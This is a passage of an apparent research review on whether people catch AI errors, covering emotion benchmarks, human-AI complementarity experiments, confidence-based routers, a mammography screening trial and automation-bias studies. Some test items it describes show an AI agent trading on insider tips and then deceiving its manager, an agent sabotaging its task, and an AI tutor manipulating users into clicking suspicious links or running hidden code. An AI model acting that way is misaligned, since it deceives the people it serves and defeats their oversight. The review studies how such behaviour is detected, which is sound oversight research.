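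AttuneBench shows that models are far from perfect at this, but it doesn't show that people are better. Three outside readers who tried seven of the conversations scored between chance and 72% on preferences. All 11 models were worse at tracking the emotions of participants with a mental health diagnosis, but the sample is tiny, with five people in one group and six in the other.

Lubrano and colleagues also gave the models each participant's personality profile and pre-conversation mood. For most models, this did not improve the overall score. Even if a nurse types the context into the record, an AI may not use it well enough to match the nurse's contextual judgement.

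### Recognising a feeling and responding to it

A model can identify emotions well and still respond badly to someone who is feeling them. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 480 items in English and Chinese in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*. Some items asked for a right answer, such as the name of an emotion or the seriousness of a crisis. Others were open conversations, which the researchers scored by comparing models' replies in pairs and converting the results into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players.

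In both languages, GPT-5 came second on the right-or-wrong items, but in conversation it came last in Chinese and second to last in English. Kimi K2 had the best rating for English conversation, although it got 47% of the English right-or-wrong items correct, compared with GPT-5's 54%. In English conversation, GPT-5 ranked second for helping users manage their emotions but last for sounding natural.

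In one Chinese conversation, a user said she had prepared a candlelit anniversary dinner, but her husband came home late without a gift. He had remembered the birthday of a colleague's wife. GPT-5 briefly acknowledged her feelings, then moved on to communication frameworks and a list of options. Another model, Doubao-Seed-1.6, put into words the hurt she had only implied.

All nine models had trouble with hidden emotions. In English, none recognised more than 38% of them, whereas the best model recognised 60% of openly expressed emotions. In one example, a senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal immature without saying what is wrong with it, and the junior asks whether he has any specific suggestions. Most models read this as a sense of grievance, but the answer key says aversion or dissatisfaction. The difference is small, and some people would probably agree with the models.

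Still, supporters of human review would expect people to help when emotion is hidden, as with the surgical patient whose silence might mean sepsis or grief. The models' low scores suggest that people could do better, but they don't show that people do, because Lv and colleagues compared the models with one another.

Most of the models also overestimated the danger when signals conflicted, a mistake that contextual judgement might correct. Several gave a raised risk rating to a user who complained about stress at work but was looking forward to a holiday. A reviewer who weighed the whole message could lower the rating, though this would be dangerous if the user had invented the holiday to hide a real risk.

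These studies cover models available by May 2026, and companies have released stronger ones since. Scores on written tests have probably risen further. Improvement in conversation is less certain, because Lv and colleagues found that emotional skills did not improve evenly with a model's size or general ability.

### Whether socially skilled people work better with AI

Emotional skill might also help indirectly, by making someone better at working with an AI on any task. The closest evidence concerns theory of mind, the ability to work out what another agent knows, believes or wants. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed existing results from 667 people and 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each person first answered a few questions alone, then answered others while chatting with a randomly assigned model, either GPT-4o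 or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B.

People working alone got 55.5% of the questions right, compared with 71% for GPT-4o and 39% for Llama. Working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by an estimated 24 percentage points, and working with Llama by 16. People with GPT-4o also did better than GPT-4o alone, which met the standard of complementarity. GPT-4o alone scored 32 points higher than Llama alone, but people working with GPT-4o scored about six points higher than people working with Llama.

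Riedl and Weidmann wanted to know whether the people who did best alone were also the ones who did best with AI. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that separates a person's ability from the difficulty of the questions they happened to get:

*log-odds of a right answer alone = ability alone − difficulty alone*

*log-odds of a right answer with AI = ability with AI − difficulty with AI*

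Log-odds express probability on a scale where 0 means 50% and 1 means about 73%. The ability to solve problems alone and the ability to solve them with an AI had a correlation of 0.34, or 0.64 among people who had answered six questions alone instead of three. Someone who is good at solving problems alone will usually be good at solving them with an AI, but there are many exceptions.

To see whether theory of mind explained the exceptions, Riedl and Weidmann had another model, GPT-4.1, read what each person had typed and score it from 0 to 5. People scored higher if they told the AI what they already knew, noticed what information it lacked, asked it to confirm something, questioned whether it was wrong, or greeted or thanked it. People scored lower if they treated the chatbot like a search engine or asked it something trivial.

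It's unclear how well these scores capture theory of mind. Scores from different AI models agreed closely with one another and moderately with the average of several human judges. Individual human judges hardly agreed with one another, with a reliability of 0.13 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

People with higher scores did better with AI, and Riedl and Weidmann report no reliable link between the scores and how well people performed alone. A real link with solo performance is still quite possible, since the estimate was 0.40 in log-odds, with a 95% interval from −0.16 to 0.99. The *additional* link when people worked with AI was 0.65, with an interval from 0.02 to 1.26, but the interval includes zero under looser statistical assumptions. The evidence for an additional link is stronger with a narrower score that leaves out rapport and counts only reasoning about what the AI knows. With that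 score, the estimate is 1.53, with an interval from 0.48 to 2.57.

Even so, theory of mind accounts for only a small part of the differences between people. Its correlation with the part of collaborative ability unrelated to solo ability was 0.22.

The same person's score also varied from question to question. When people showed more theory of mind than usual, the AI's replies tended to be better, which is hard to explain if the score only reflects who has more experience with chatbots. But the score and the reply both depend on the same message. A clear, complete message might earn a high score and get a good answer without the writer having thought about the AI's knowledge. Riedl and Weidmann controlled for length, effort, spelling and readability, but acknowledge that they cannot establish cause and effect.

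A more basic problem for the argument about emotional intelligence is that theory of mind is not the same as emotional sensitivity. Working out that a chatbot lacks a diagram takes theory of mind but involves no emotion, and nobody in this study had to perceive or manage feelings to solve a physics problem. Some of what earned a high score, such as asking the AI whether it could be wrong, is checking. If people who check more get more answers right, that is evidence for the value of checking rather than of emotional sensitivity.

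### Whether people caught the AI's mistakes

Some people in the study gave their own answer before consulting the AI, which shows what they did when the two conflicted. In 1,395 cases, the person's first answer was either right on a question the AI usually got wrong or wrong on one the AI usually got right. For these cases, Riedl and Weidmann added the share of right first answers that people kept to the share of wrong first answers that they corrected. The total would be 1 if people kept or changed their answers without regard to who was right, and 2 if they always chose correctly. It was 1.47. This is fairly good evidence for premise 3, that people can tell when their own judgement is better, at least for questions of this kind.

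Skill in the subject did not protect people from being misled. In the statistical model, people who would have been right alone ended up wrong about 15% of the time after working with GPT-4o, whether they were in the weakest, middle or strongest third of participants. With Llama, the rate was about 21%.

Riedl and Weidmann also examined data from an experiment that Bansal and colleagues published in 2021. In it, 1,621 people either worked alone or saw an AI's answer, confidence and explanation before giving their own answer. Those shown the AI's output could not ask it questions, so their position was closer to that of a nurse who sees a risk rating on a screen. In two tasks, participants judged whether a book or beer review was positive or negative. The third used reasoning questions from an American law school admission test.

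| | Book reviews | Beer reviews | Law school questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 84% | 84% | 65% |
| People alone | 87.7% | 81.5% | 58.2% |
| People with AI | 91.2% | 88.9% | 69.3% |
| Effect of advice when AI was right | +6.3 points | +11.3 points | +24.7 points |
| Effect of advice when AI was wrong | −10.9 points | −13.2 points | −14.2 points |

People who had AI advice did better than both people alone and the AI alone on all three tasks. But on all 23 items that the AI got wrong, people who saw its advice did worse than people who worked without it. This happened even though two of the three tasks involved recognising feeling in a text, if only in a simple form.

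People still caught some of the AI's errors. Judging from the published figures, when the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice gave the right answer about 70% of the time on book reviews, 73% on beer reviews and 44% on the law school questions. Without the advice, they would have been right about 81%, 86% and 59% of the time. Adding a person therefore corrected many of the mistakes the AI would have made alone, but the AI's advice also caused some mistakes that people would not have made alone.

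In every 100 answers about book reviews, people's overrides fixed about 11 of the AI's errors and spoiled about 4 of its right answers, a net gain of about 7. On the law school questions, they fixed about 15 or 16 and spoiled about 11, a net gain of about 4 or 5. Measured against the better of the two judges, people achieved 38% of the gain a perfect router would have made on book reviews, 36% on beer reviews and 21% on the law school questions. The law school task had only 20 questions, and Riedl and Weidmann calculate that the advantage there might disappear with a different set.

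People also differed widely in how much they deferred to the AI, and on beer reviews and law school questions this varied almost as much as their judgement did. Those who deferred more did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, so a change in the AI's error rate could change who looks like a good reviewer.

In the chat data, however, people improved even on questions that the AI usually got wrong alone. Riedl and Weidmann see this difference as evidence that conversation itself helps. That may well be true, but the two sets of results also differ in other ways. In the advice experiment, the answer on the screen was wrong on all 23 of those items. In the chat data, the AI had failed these questions more than half the time when working alone, so it might still have given some people the right answer.

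The advice experiment has no typed messages to score, so it can't show whether people with better theory of mind are better at resisting bad advice. The AI systems are also old. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B date from 2024, and the system that judged the reviews was a simpler program that could not chat. A newer model would get more of these questions right, leaving people fewer errors to catch.

### Emotional intelligence, trust and decisions

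In *Emotional Intelligence and Adolescents’ Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Piombo, La Grutta and colleagues (2025) surveyed 170 teenagers and 175 parents, mostly in southern Italy. Teenagers who rated their own emotional intelligence higher used AI less often and trusted it less. People who trust AI less might also accept fewer of its mistakes.

The study did not measure whether respondents could tell good AI output from bad, so lower trust may just mean more disuse. Two of the five questions about trust were whether AI gives better advice than the respondent's family and whether it does so than their friends, so the answers also depend on the family and friends. A teenager with supportive parents may have both higher emotional intelligence and less reason to ask a chatbot how to behave. Piombo and colleagues did find that warmer, less rigid parenting went with lower use and trust, but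 they say that their data cannot establish causes.

Another limitation is that the teenagers rated themselves. Self-rated emotional intelligence, which psychologists call trait emotional intelligence, differs from the abilities in Mayer and Salovey's model. It also seems to have little to do with making good decisions. *The roles of ability emotional intelligence in predicting affective decision-making* (Sambol, Suleyman and Ball, 2025) reviews earlier work on gambling-style tasks and reports that studies using self-ratings generally found no relationship between emotional intelligence and performance.

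Sambol and colleagues tested abilities instead. They gave 149 adults three gambling games and the Mayer-Salovey-Caruso Emotional Intelligence Test, which includes rating the emotion in photographs of faces. In the Iowa Gambling Task, players draw from four decks of cards and have to learn that the two with the biggest rewards lose money over time. In the Columbia Card Task, they turn over cards at known odds and decide when to stop. In the third game, they earn money by pumping up a balloon without knowing when it will burst.

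People who were better at understanding emotions made better choices in the two card games, and the link held after the researchers controlled for working memory. The correlations were weak (0.24 and 0.21), each accounting for about 5% of the differences in players' choices. Emotional intelligence had no significant link with performance in the balloon game.

The details don't fit the popular version of the argument well. *Perceiving* emotions, the skill people usually have in mind when they say a human would notice something, was almost unrelated to performance in either card game. So was managing emotions, although Sambol and colleagues had expected it to help. Players also saw their wins and losses immediately and could learn from them, whereas someone who reviews loan refusals or risk ratings may never find out which of their overrides were right.

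General intelligence might also explain part of the link, because Sambol and colleagues controlled for working memory but not for the other abilities that IQ tests measure. Another review, *The Relationship between Emotional Intelligence and Cool and Hot Cognitive Processes*, describes a study in which scores on the same emotional test correlated with results on the Iowa task but did not help predict them once IQ was taken into account. That study had only 65 participants, so it could easily have missed a small effect.

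Understanding emotions could still help a reviewer set aside feelings that are irrelevant to a decision. *The Emotionally Intelligent Decision Maker* describes two experiments on anxiety unrelated to the decision at hand. In the first, this anxiety made people avoid risk, especially those who were worse at understanding emotions. The proposed explanation is that people who understand emotions well can tell what caused a feeling, and so can disregard it when the cause is irrelevant.

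This could matter because unease sometimes makes people doubt an AI's output. A nurse who can tell that her unease comes from an argument at breakfast rather than from her patient should raise fewer of the false alarms that make rare errors hard to correct. But these experiments did not involve AI or ask participants to catch errors.

None of these studies measured people's emotional intelligence and then counted how many AI errors the same people caught. A fair study would measure emotional intelligence with an ability test instead of self-ratings, and would control for general intelligence and knowledge of the subject. It would mix right outputs with wrong ones, since a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error. At least some of the errors would also have to be detectable from emotional cues, such as an AI recording that a patient is fine because he says so, when his voice suggests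 otherwise. Without such errors, a failure to find any effect would show only that emotional skill doesn't help people catch errors unrelated to emotion, such as wrong answers to physics questions.

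## Experiments comparing people, AI and the two together

Researchers have run more than 150 experiments that compare people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the pair does better than the person working alone but worse than whichever of the two is better alone.

### What the averages show

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023, most of which used older kinds of AI than today's chatbots. It reported differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by how widely individual scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Person-AI pairs scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever of the person or the AI did better working alone.

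How well the pair did depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The pair beat both by 0.46 when people outperformed the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI outperformed people. In one set of experiments, people judged different kinds of material with help from an AI that was 73% accurate. On bird photographs, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. On hotel reviews, some of them fake, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was still below the AI's own 73%.

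Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at knowing when to trust it. This may be true, but part of the pattern arises because overriding the AI improves accuracy only if the person is more likely than the AI to be right in the cases they override. On the hotel reviews, the share of cases where only the AI was right was 18 percentage points larger than the share where only the person was right, so overrides had more chances to add errors than to correct them.

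Results also depended on the type of task. When people chose from a fixed set of options, pairs scored 0.27 below the better of the person and the AI working alone. Pairs scored 0.19 above it on tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, but there were only 34 such results and the gain could be due to chance. The result for decisions is more relevant here, because checking an AI's output usually means choosing whether to accept or reject it.

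The same researchers have since built a meta-analysis that updates itself (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). *AutoAnalysis* covers 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier review. The results follow the same pattern, with human-AI pairs scoring 0.53 higher than people alone but 0.35 lower than the better of the two working alone. Leaving out the most unusual experiments reduced the shortfall to 0.20.

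Only 171 of the 1,955 results in *AutoAnalysis* could be used to calculate that shortfall, because the other experiments did not measure the AI alone. More than 90% of the results therefore can't show whether the person added anything to the AI. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, which could introduce errors. A second AI from a different company checked 30 papers and found no wrong averages or sample sizes.

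Pairs did better in experiments where the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. This finding is tentative because Vaccaro and colleagues compared many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of comparisons, and experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. Only three experiments in the 2024 review split the task in advance. In more than 95% of cases, people made the final decision after seeing the AI's input.

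### How often people could correct the AI

The best source on which errors people correct is an experiment that Shi and colleagues ran in July and August 2026, since an average across hundreds of experiments can't show this. They recruited 416 people online and used 3,957 items from eight sets of questions relevant to AI safety. Three people judged each item without help, and their most common answer counted as the committee's.

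The main AI models were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, and some extra tests used a small model, Qwen3.5-9B. Stronger models now exist, including GPT-6 Astra, which extracts the data for *AutoAnalysis*. They would probably make fewer errors for people to correct.

The committees were right on 62.5% of items and Sonnet on 65.3%. Only the committees were right on 12.7% of items (the opportunity), and only Sonnet was right on 15.5% (the deferral risk), so a perfect router would have scored 78.0%. This is good evidence for premise 1, that people and machines err on different cases. People were also more useful partners for Sonnet than a second AI. On the items that the researchers held back for testing, a perfect router would have scored 79.1% with Sonnet and the committees, but 74.9% with Sonnet and Gemini.

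Two features of the experiment make people look more useful than they would be in most workplaces. First, the researchers picked sets of questions on which a trial model scored below 70%, so there were many AI errors to find. Second, a committee of three is more accurate than one reviewer; on questions about culture, for example, committees were right 71% of the time and individuals 60%.

The table shows how the balance varied across the 3,163 test items. The last two columns follow from the published accuracies.

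| Task | People right | Sonnet right | Only people right | Only Sonnet right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the chatbot reply that a user preferred | 46% | 53% | 17% | 24% |
| Solve logic and language puzzles | 40% | 49% | 11% | 21% |
| Judge answers about cultures as true or false | 71% | 73% | 11% | 13% |
| Answer factual questions by searching the web | 80% | 81% | 10% | 11% |
| Decide whether an AI's message is deceptive | 47% | 47% | 15% | 15% |
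| Decide when groups should be treated differently | 38% | 84% | 7% | 53% |
| Decide whether a household robot should refuse a task | 85% | 78% | 10% | 4% |
| Decide whether an AI agent is sabotaging its task | 61% | 69% | 16% | 24% |

The household tasks were the only ones where people clearly corrected Sonnet more often than Sonnet would have corrected them. On the other tasks, a reviewer who always preferred their own answer would have gained almost nothing or made things worse.

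### Whether emotion explains the corrections

The committees did no better than chance at choosing between chatbot replies in items from AttuneBench, where the right answer is the reply that the original participant preferred. They were right 46% of the time, while Sonnet did slightly better than chance, at 53%. If emotional sensitivity were what lets people catch AI errors, people should have done especially well on these items.

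When people and Sonnet disagreed over two nearly identical replies, people did better, with 42 right answers to Sonnet's 25. In disagreements over the other pairs, Sonnet was right 75 times and people 28 times. Using the committee's choice in every disagreement would have corrected 70 of Sonnet's answers and replaced 100 correct ones with wrong ones.

It's not clear that emotion explains even the advantage on near-identical pairs. In one example, a user asks whether music can have bad effects on hormones. Both replies make the same four points, but one ends by asking whether those points resemble what the user saw in a film, while the other adds a generic introduction and conclusion. The participant and all three raters preferred the reply with the question, but both models chose the other. The raters may have found the question warmer, or they may have disliked the padding.

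The test was also harsh on people, because the researchers left out the earlier conversation. A question about a film could seem thoughtful to someone who had just mentioned one and bizarre to anyone else. A colleague who had followed the whole conversation might have done much better, but so might Sonnet if it had been given the same context.

People's clearest success was with household robots. On tasks that spelled out the objects and actions, they correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only 2 that people accepted. Some of this was general caution, since people also refused 15 safe tasks that Sonnet correctly accepted, while Sonnet refused only 1 that people correctly accepted. But caution can't explain why people did better than Gemini on unsafe tasks, because the two did about equally well on safe ones. Only people were right on 20 unsafe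 tasks and 13 safe ones, and only Gemini was right on 8 unsafe tasks and 14 safe ones.

Recognising danger in a kitchen takes everyday experience and has no obvious connection with emotion. Some of the official answers are also debatable. Shi and colleagues cite a robot that was supposed to refuse to slice a potato without guidance.

People also made fewer false accusations of deception. In one group of items, an AI agent trades shares after receiving insider tips, then reports to its manager. Sonnet wrongly called 31 of these reports deceptive that people judged correctly, and people wrongly called 2 deceptive that Sonnet judged correctly. However, Sonnet caught 4 deceptive reports that people missed, and people caught none that Sonnet missed.

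In signal detection terms, people may just have had a higher threshold for accusing the agent, without being better at telling the two kinds of report apart. Their judgements would still have improved the results here, but so might an instruction telling Sonnet to accuse less readily.

On the cultural questions, many of the corrections seem to reflect the test's format. More than nine in ten questions had exactly one true answer. When Sonnet marked several answers as true and people disagreed, people were right 96 times and Sonnet 23 times. When Sonnet marked exactly one, it was right in 133 disagreements and people in 20. People may have known more about the customs, or they may have expected a quiz question to have a single answer.

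*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence for social sensitivity. Some of its test items were conversations in which an AI posed as a helpful tutor while trying to get the user to click a suspicious link, run hidden code or find a researcher's email address. People tended to notice social manipulation, while GPT-5-mini, the AI in this study, tended to notice technical threats. In another set of conversations, people spotted signs familiar from everyday fraud, and GPT-5-mini spotted sabotage hidden in routine work.

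Noticing that a friendly tutor is steering someone seems to take an understanding of other people, but on the tutor conversations, people were right 83% of the time and the AI 82%, a difference of one conversation out of 60.

Shi and colleagues used these observations to write instructions for a router, a language model that sent each question to either people or an AI. They instructed it to choose people for conversations involving emotional pressure, inappropriate rapport or the slow building of trust, and for several unrelated kinds of task. Across the eight sets, the router scored about one percentage point below the AI alone, a difference that could be due to chance. On the deception items it scored about 5 points higher than the AI, but sending all of those items to people would have been better still. This is weak evidence about emotion because the emotional instructions were only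 part of the prompt, but it suggests that people's strengths in one set of tasks may not carry over to another.

### Why routers found so few of the corrections

Real routers mostly have to rely on confidence, which did not work well in the October experiment. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of question set, confidence measure and human–AI pairing. Even when they chose the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the test results, the routers averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better single source.

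Some combinations helped. Following whichever was more confident, Sonnet or an unaided committee, raised accuracy on the test items from 67.0% to 67.9%. Always choosing the better of the two on each item would have reached 79.1%, so this rule achieved about 7% of the possible gain.

Confidence did not separate right answers from wrong ones well enough. If one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, Sonnet's stated confidence would be higher for the right one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Gemini's would be higher for the right one 68% of the time, and agreement among the human raters would be higher 64% of the time. Rescaling the scores to improve calibration did not necessarily improve this ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, known as metacognitive sensitivity.

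The routers also missed the corrections that mattered most for safety. On the household, deception and sabotage tasks, three methods all missed the same corrections, about 59% of those humans could have made. On the other tasks, all three missed only 3% or 4%. The researchers had asked Sonnet each question five times and treated agreement among its answers as confidence. On unsafe household tasks, Sonnet often gave the same wrong answer all five times, and 39 human corrections were lost as a result. A hospital that asks for human review only when its AI seems unsure would also miss the AI's confident mistakes.

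Xu and colleagues had found much the same thing in May. Their best router scored 69.3%, compared with 68.9% for GPT-5-mini alone. The difference is about four answers on 952 test items, and the researchers calculate that their study had very little chance of detecting an effect so small. People working alone scored 49.9% and were right on only 8.9% of items when the AI was wrong. On the deception items, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

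Confidence worked better in an earlier study of fact-checking. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people and an AI with a search engine check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, and the majority vote of several people was right 80.6%. The AI checked each sentence up to 50 times, and its confidence was the share of attempts that reached the same verdict.

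People took over the 280 sentences on which that share was 62% or less. The AI was right on 60.5% of these, while people were right on 71.3%. The combined score rose to 89.3%, which meets the standard of complementarity. The researchers picked 62% because it gave one of the best results on these same sentences, so the gain would probably be a little smaller on new ones.

The router worked because the AI's accuracy fell much further than people's on difficult sentences, so low confidence from the AI was a useful sign that people would do better. Rishub Jain also led the May and October studies, which tried to extend this result to more kinds of task, but neither found a comparable gain across all of them. Routing by confidence may suit fact-checking better than detecting deception or unsafe plans, where the AI can be wrong with high confidence.

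### What happened when the AI helped people judge

In the results above, people answered without help. Shi and colleagues also tested two kinds of assistance. In one, Sonnet gave people three possible answers in random order, with a short reason for each. In the other, Gemini broke the task into smaller questions, answered those it was confident about and left the rest to the person.

Overall accuracy hardly changed. The committees scored 62.5% without help, 61.7% with Sonnet's list and 64.5% with Gemini's questions. But people became much worse at correcting the AI. On items Sonnet got wrong, committee accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with Sonnet's list. On items Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8% with Gemini's questions. Accuracy rose on items the models got right, so the loss did not show in the overall average.

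The researchers did not randomly assign people to the conditions, so other differences between the groups may have contributed to the fall. But the fall was large and similar for both kinds of help, and it is what would happen if people tended to adopt the AI's view.

In one example that bears directly on emotional judgement, a user worried that writing for streaming audiences had changed the art. One reply engaged with this specific worry and ended with a question. The other began by calling the concern "completely valid and shared by many". The user and all three people who judged without help preferred the first reply.

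Gemini then asked another three people which reply was more empathetic, on a form where it had already chosen the second with 100% confidence. All three chose the second, though they had the chance to use their own sense of empathy.

Xu and colleagues found a milder version of this effect. On 122 test questions where GPT-5-mini was unsure, showing people its two most likely answers raised their individual accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points when the AI was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the smaller rise could be due to chance. The suggestions didn't make people worse at correcting the AI's errors, but most of the benefit came from accepting its correct answers.

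Jain and colleagues looked for a kind of help that would improve people's judgement without replacing it. They ran ten versions of their fact-checking task, each with different people. Some people worked alone, and others saw combinations of search results, quotations from websites, and the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence.

The best version showed the search results and quotations but left out the reasoning and the verdict. On sentences that were difficult for the AI, individual accuracy rose from 69.3% to 73.3%. People's accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's hidden verdict was right, and it did not fall when the verdict was wrong, though it may have risen slightly, from 61.5% to 64.0%.

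People who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict as well as the evidence were right even more often when the AI was right (84% to 86%), but did worse than unaided people when it was wrong. People can reach a different conclusion from the evidence than the AI did, so a quotation may be useful even if the AI misunderstood it.

When people with this evidence took over the AI's doubtful sentences, the combined score reached 91.3%, up from 89.3% with unaided people. Practice may explain some of this increase, because many of the people had probably done the task before. In a later round, practised but unaided people brought the combined score to 90.3%. By then the evidence no longer made a measurable difference, and seeing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate. An organisation that tests a review screen on new staff may therefore need to test it again a few months later.

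### A trial in which AI decided how many people looked

The MASAI trial in Sweden used AI differently and had better results. In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast. The researchers randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to either this standard method or reading with AI support.

The AI gave each woman's images a risk score from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read the images if the score was 1 to 9, and two read them if it was 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports a 44% reduction in reading work.

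The final results depend on interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. A good programme has few of them. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the main figures:

| | AI support | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
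| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial aimed to show that AI support would not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%, and it narrowly succeeded. The rate with AI support was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a 95% interval of 0.65 to 1.18. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) describes this as a 12% reduction, but there were 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without, a difference that could easily be chance.

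The increase in cancers found at screening is better established. Radiologists found 338 with AI support and 262 without it. But there were only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the 76 extra cancers would probably not have been found within two years without AI. Finding them early may have saved some women from serious illness, but some of the cancers might never have caused harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* supports the more hopeful view, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

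MASAI avoided several of the problems that made the routers fail in the October experiment. A radiologist read every scan, so MASAI's rule never had to choose between a radiologist's answer and the AI's. If the AI wrongly gave a cancer a low score, one radiologist read the scan instead of two. The score was also a fairly good guide to where a second reader would be useful. In a separate study of the software version that MASAI used, 87% of the cancers found at screening had a score of 10.

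The trial had no AI-only group, so it can't show complementarity, because the AI might have done as well alone. ecancer quotes the first author, Jessie Gommers, as saying that the results do not support replacing radiologists. She is right, because the trial didn't test replacing them. The radiologists were also moderately to highly experienced, and all the sites were in one country and used the same AI system and type of mammography machine.

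MASAI also does not show that people are good at catching AI errors. The researchers did not report how often radiologists rejected the AI's marks or found cancers that it had scored as low risk. The extra cancers may have been found more because the AI drew attention to things that radiologists would have missed than because radiologists corrected the AI.

The method did not require radiologists to sense a woman's emotions, such as worry, or to know anything about her life. The examination went ahead as usual, and the AI was used only afterwards, when radiologists read the images.

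## Experiments on how reviewers respond to wrong AI advice

MASAI reveals little about what people do when an AI is wrong. Experiments with planted errors test this directly, and those that also include correct outputs can show how many correct answers reviewers make wrong.

### Planted errors in medical scans

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a purported AI system. The radiologists gave each image a BI-RADS category, a standard code that describes what the image shows and helps doctors decide what to do next. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. The system was wrong on 12 of the other 40.

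| Radiologists | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Errors fixed, out of 12 | Right answers spoiled, out of 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 2.4 | 5.7 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 3.0 | 5.2 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 5.5 | 5.0 |

The last two columns are estimates, calculated by applying the published percentages to the final 40 mammograms. By these estimates, the very experienced group fixed about as many wrong answers as it spoiled right ones, and the other two groups spoiled more than they fixed. According to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), the very experienced group had only five members, who averaged more than 15 years of experience.

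The inexperienced group's accuracy in the table, 80% with right suggestions and 20% with wrong ones, comes from different mammograms, and the radiologists did not read the same images without suggestions. Part of the gap must therefore reflect how much the right suggestions helped, not only the harm done by wrong ones. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, adds that the AI was simulated, that its error rate was far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and that the readings had no consequences for patients. The experiment is good evidence that wrong advice can sway radiologists at every level of experience, but a poor guide to how often this happens in a hospital.

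*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a smaller experiment, compared readings with and without AI, which the mammography study did not. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on the same 20 brain scans under both conditions. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

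Experience protected these readers completely but the mammogram readers only partly. This difference may be due to chance, since each group had so few readers. Sánchez suggests that people can check an AI's output with less effort when it points to a particular spot than when it gives a conclusion. A BI-RADS category is a conclusion, but the mammography system also displayed a heatmap, so its users had something to inspect too.

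Both experiments mostly concern commission errors, in which people follow a wrong instruction. Sánchez also describes an eye-tracking study of omission errors. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers the AI missed, the readers caught a median of 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that they also looked at these cases less often and for less time with the prompts. This matters for the claim that people notice oddities, because reviewers are less likely to notice something odd if they look less.

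*Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites a 2004 study in which experienced physicians reading mammograms failed to overrule wrong computer advice in 33% to 48% of cases.

### An AI that got steadily worse

A reviewer may also have to notice that a system which used to work has broken down. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested this on 48 participants. The paper describes them all as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant listened to 40 recorded heartbeats and classified them as normal or abnormal using an AI's recommendations.

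The researchers chose the AI's answers themselves but told participants that it had been 96% accurate in testing. It was right on 9 of the first 10 recordings, 6 of the next 10, 5 of the next 10 and none of the last 10. In the last block, the on-screen picture of the sound also came from a different recording, as an extra clue that something had gone wrong.

Participants' accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Schlicker and colleagues suggest two standards for successful oversight. The person and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the person alone. In the first block, participants did worse than the AI, which was 90% accurate. In the other three blocks, they did better than the AI but worse than people working without it.

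Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned the decline unprompted, and only 18 reported it when the researchers asked whether the system had changed. In the last block, where every recommendation was wrong, participants still rated their trust in the system at 3.03 out of 5 on average, down from 3.40 at the start.

Half of the participants had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which is meant to make people think about a case themselves instead of simply adopting the AI's answer, but it did not help. In the last block, participants who answered first got 52% right, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's recommendation first. Each group had only 24 people, and the gap in that block alone could be chance, so it is safer to conclude that the technique had no benefit than that it did harm.

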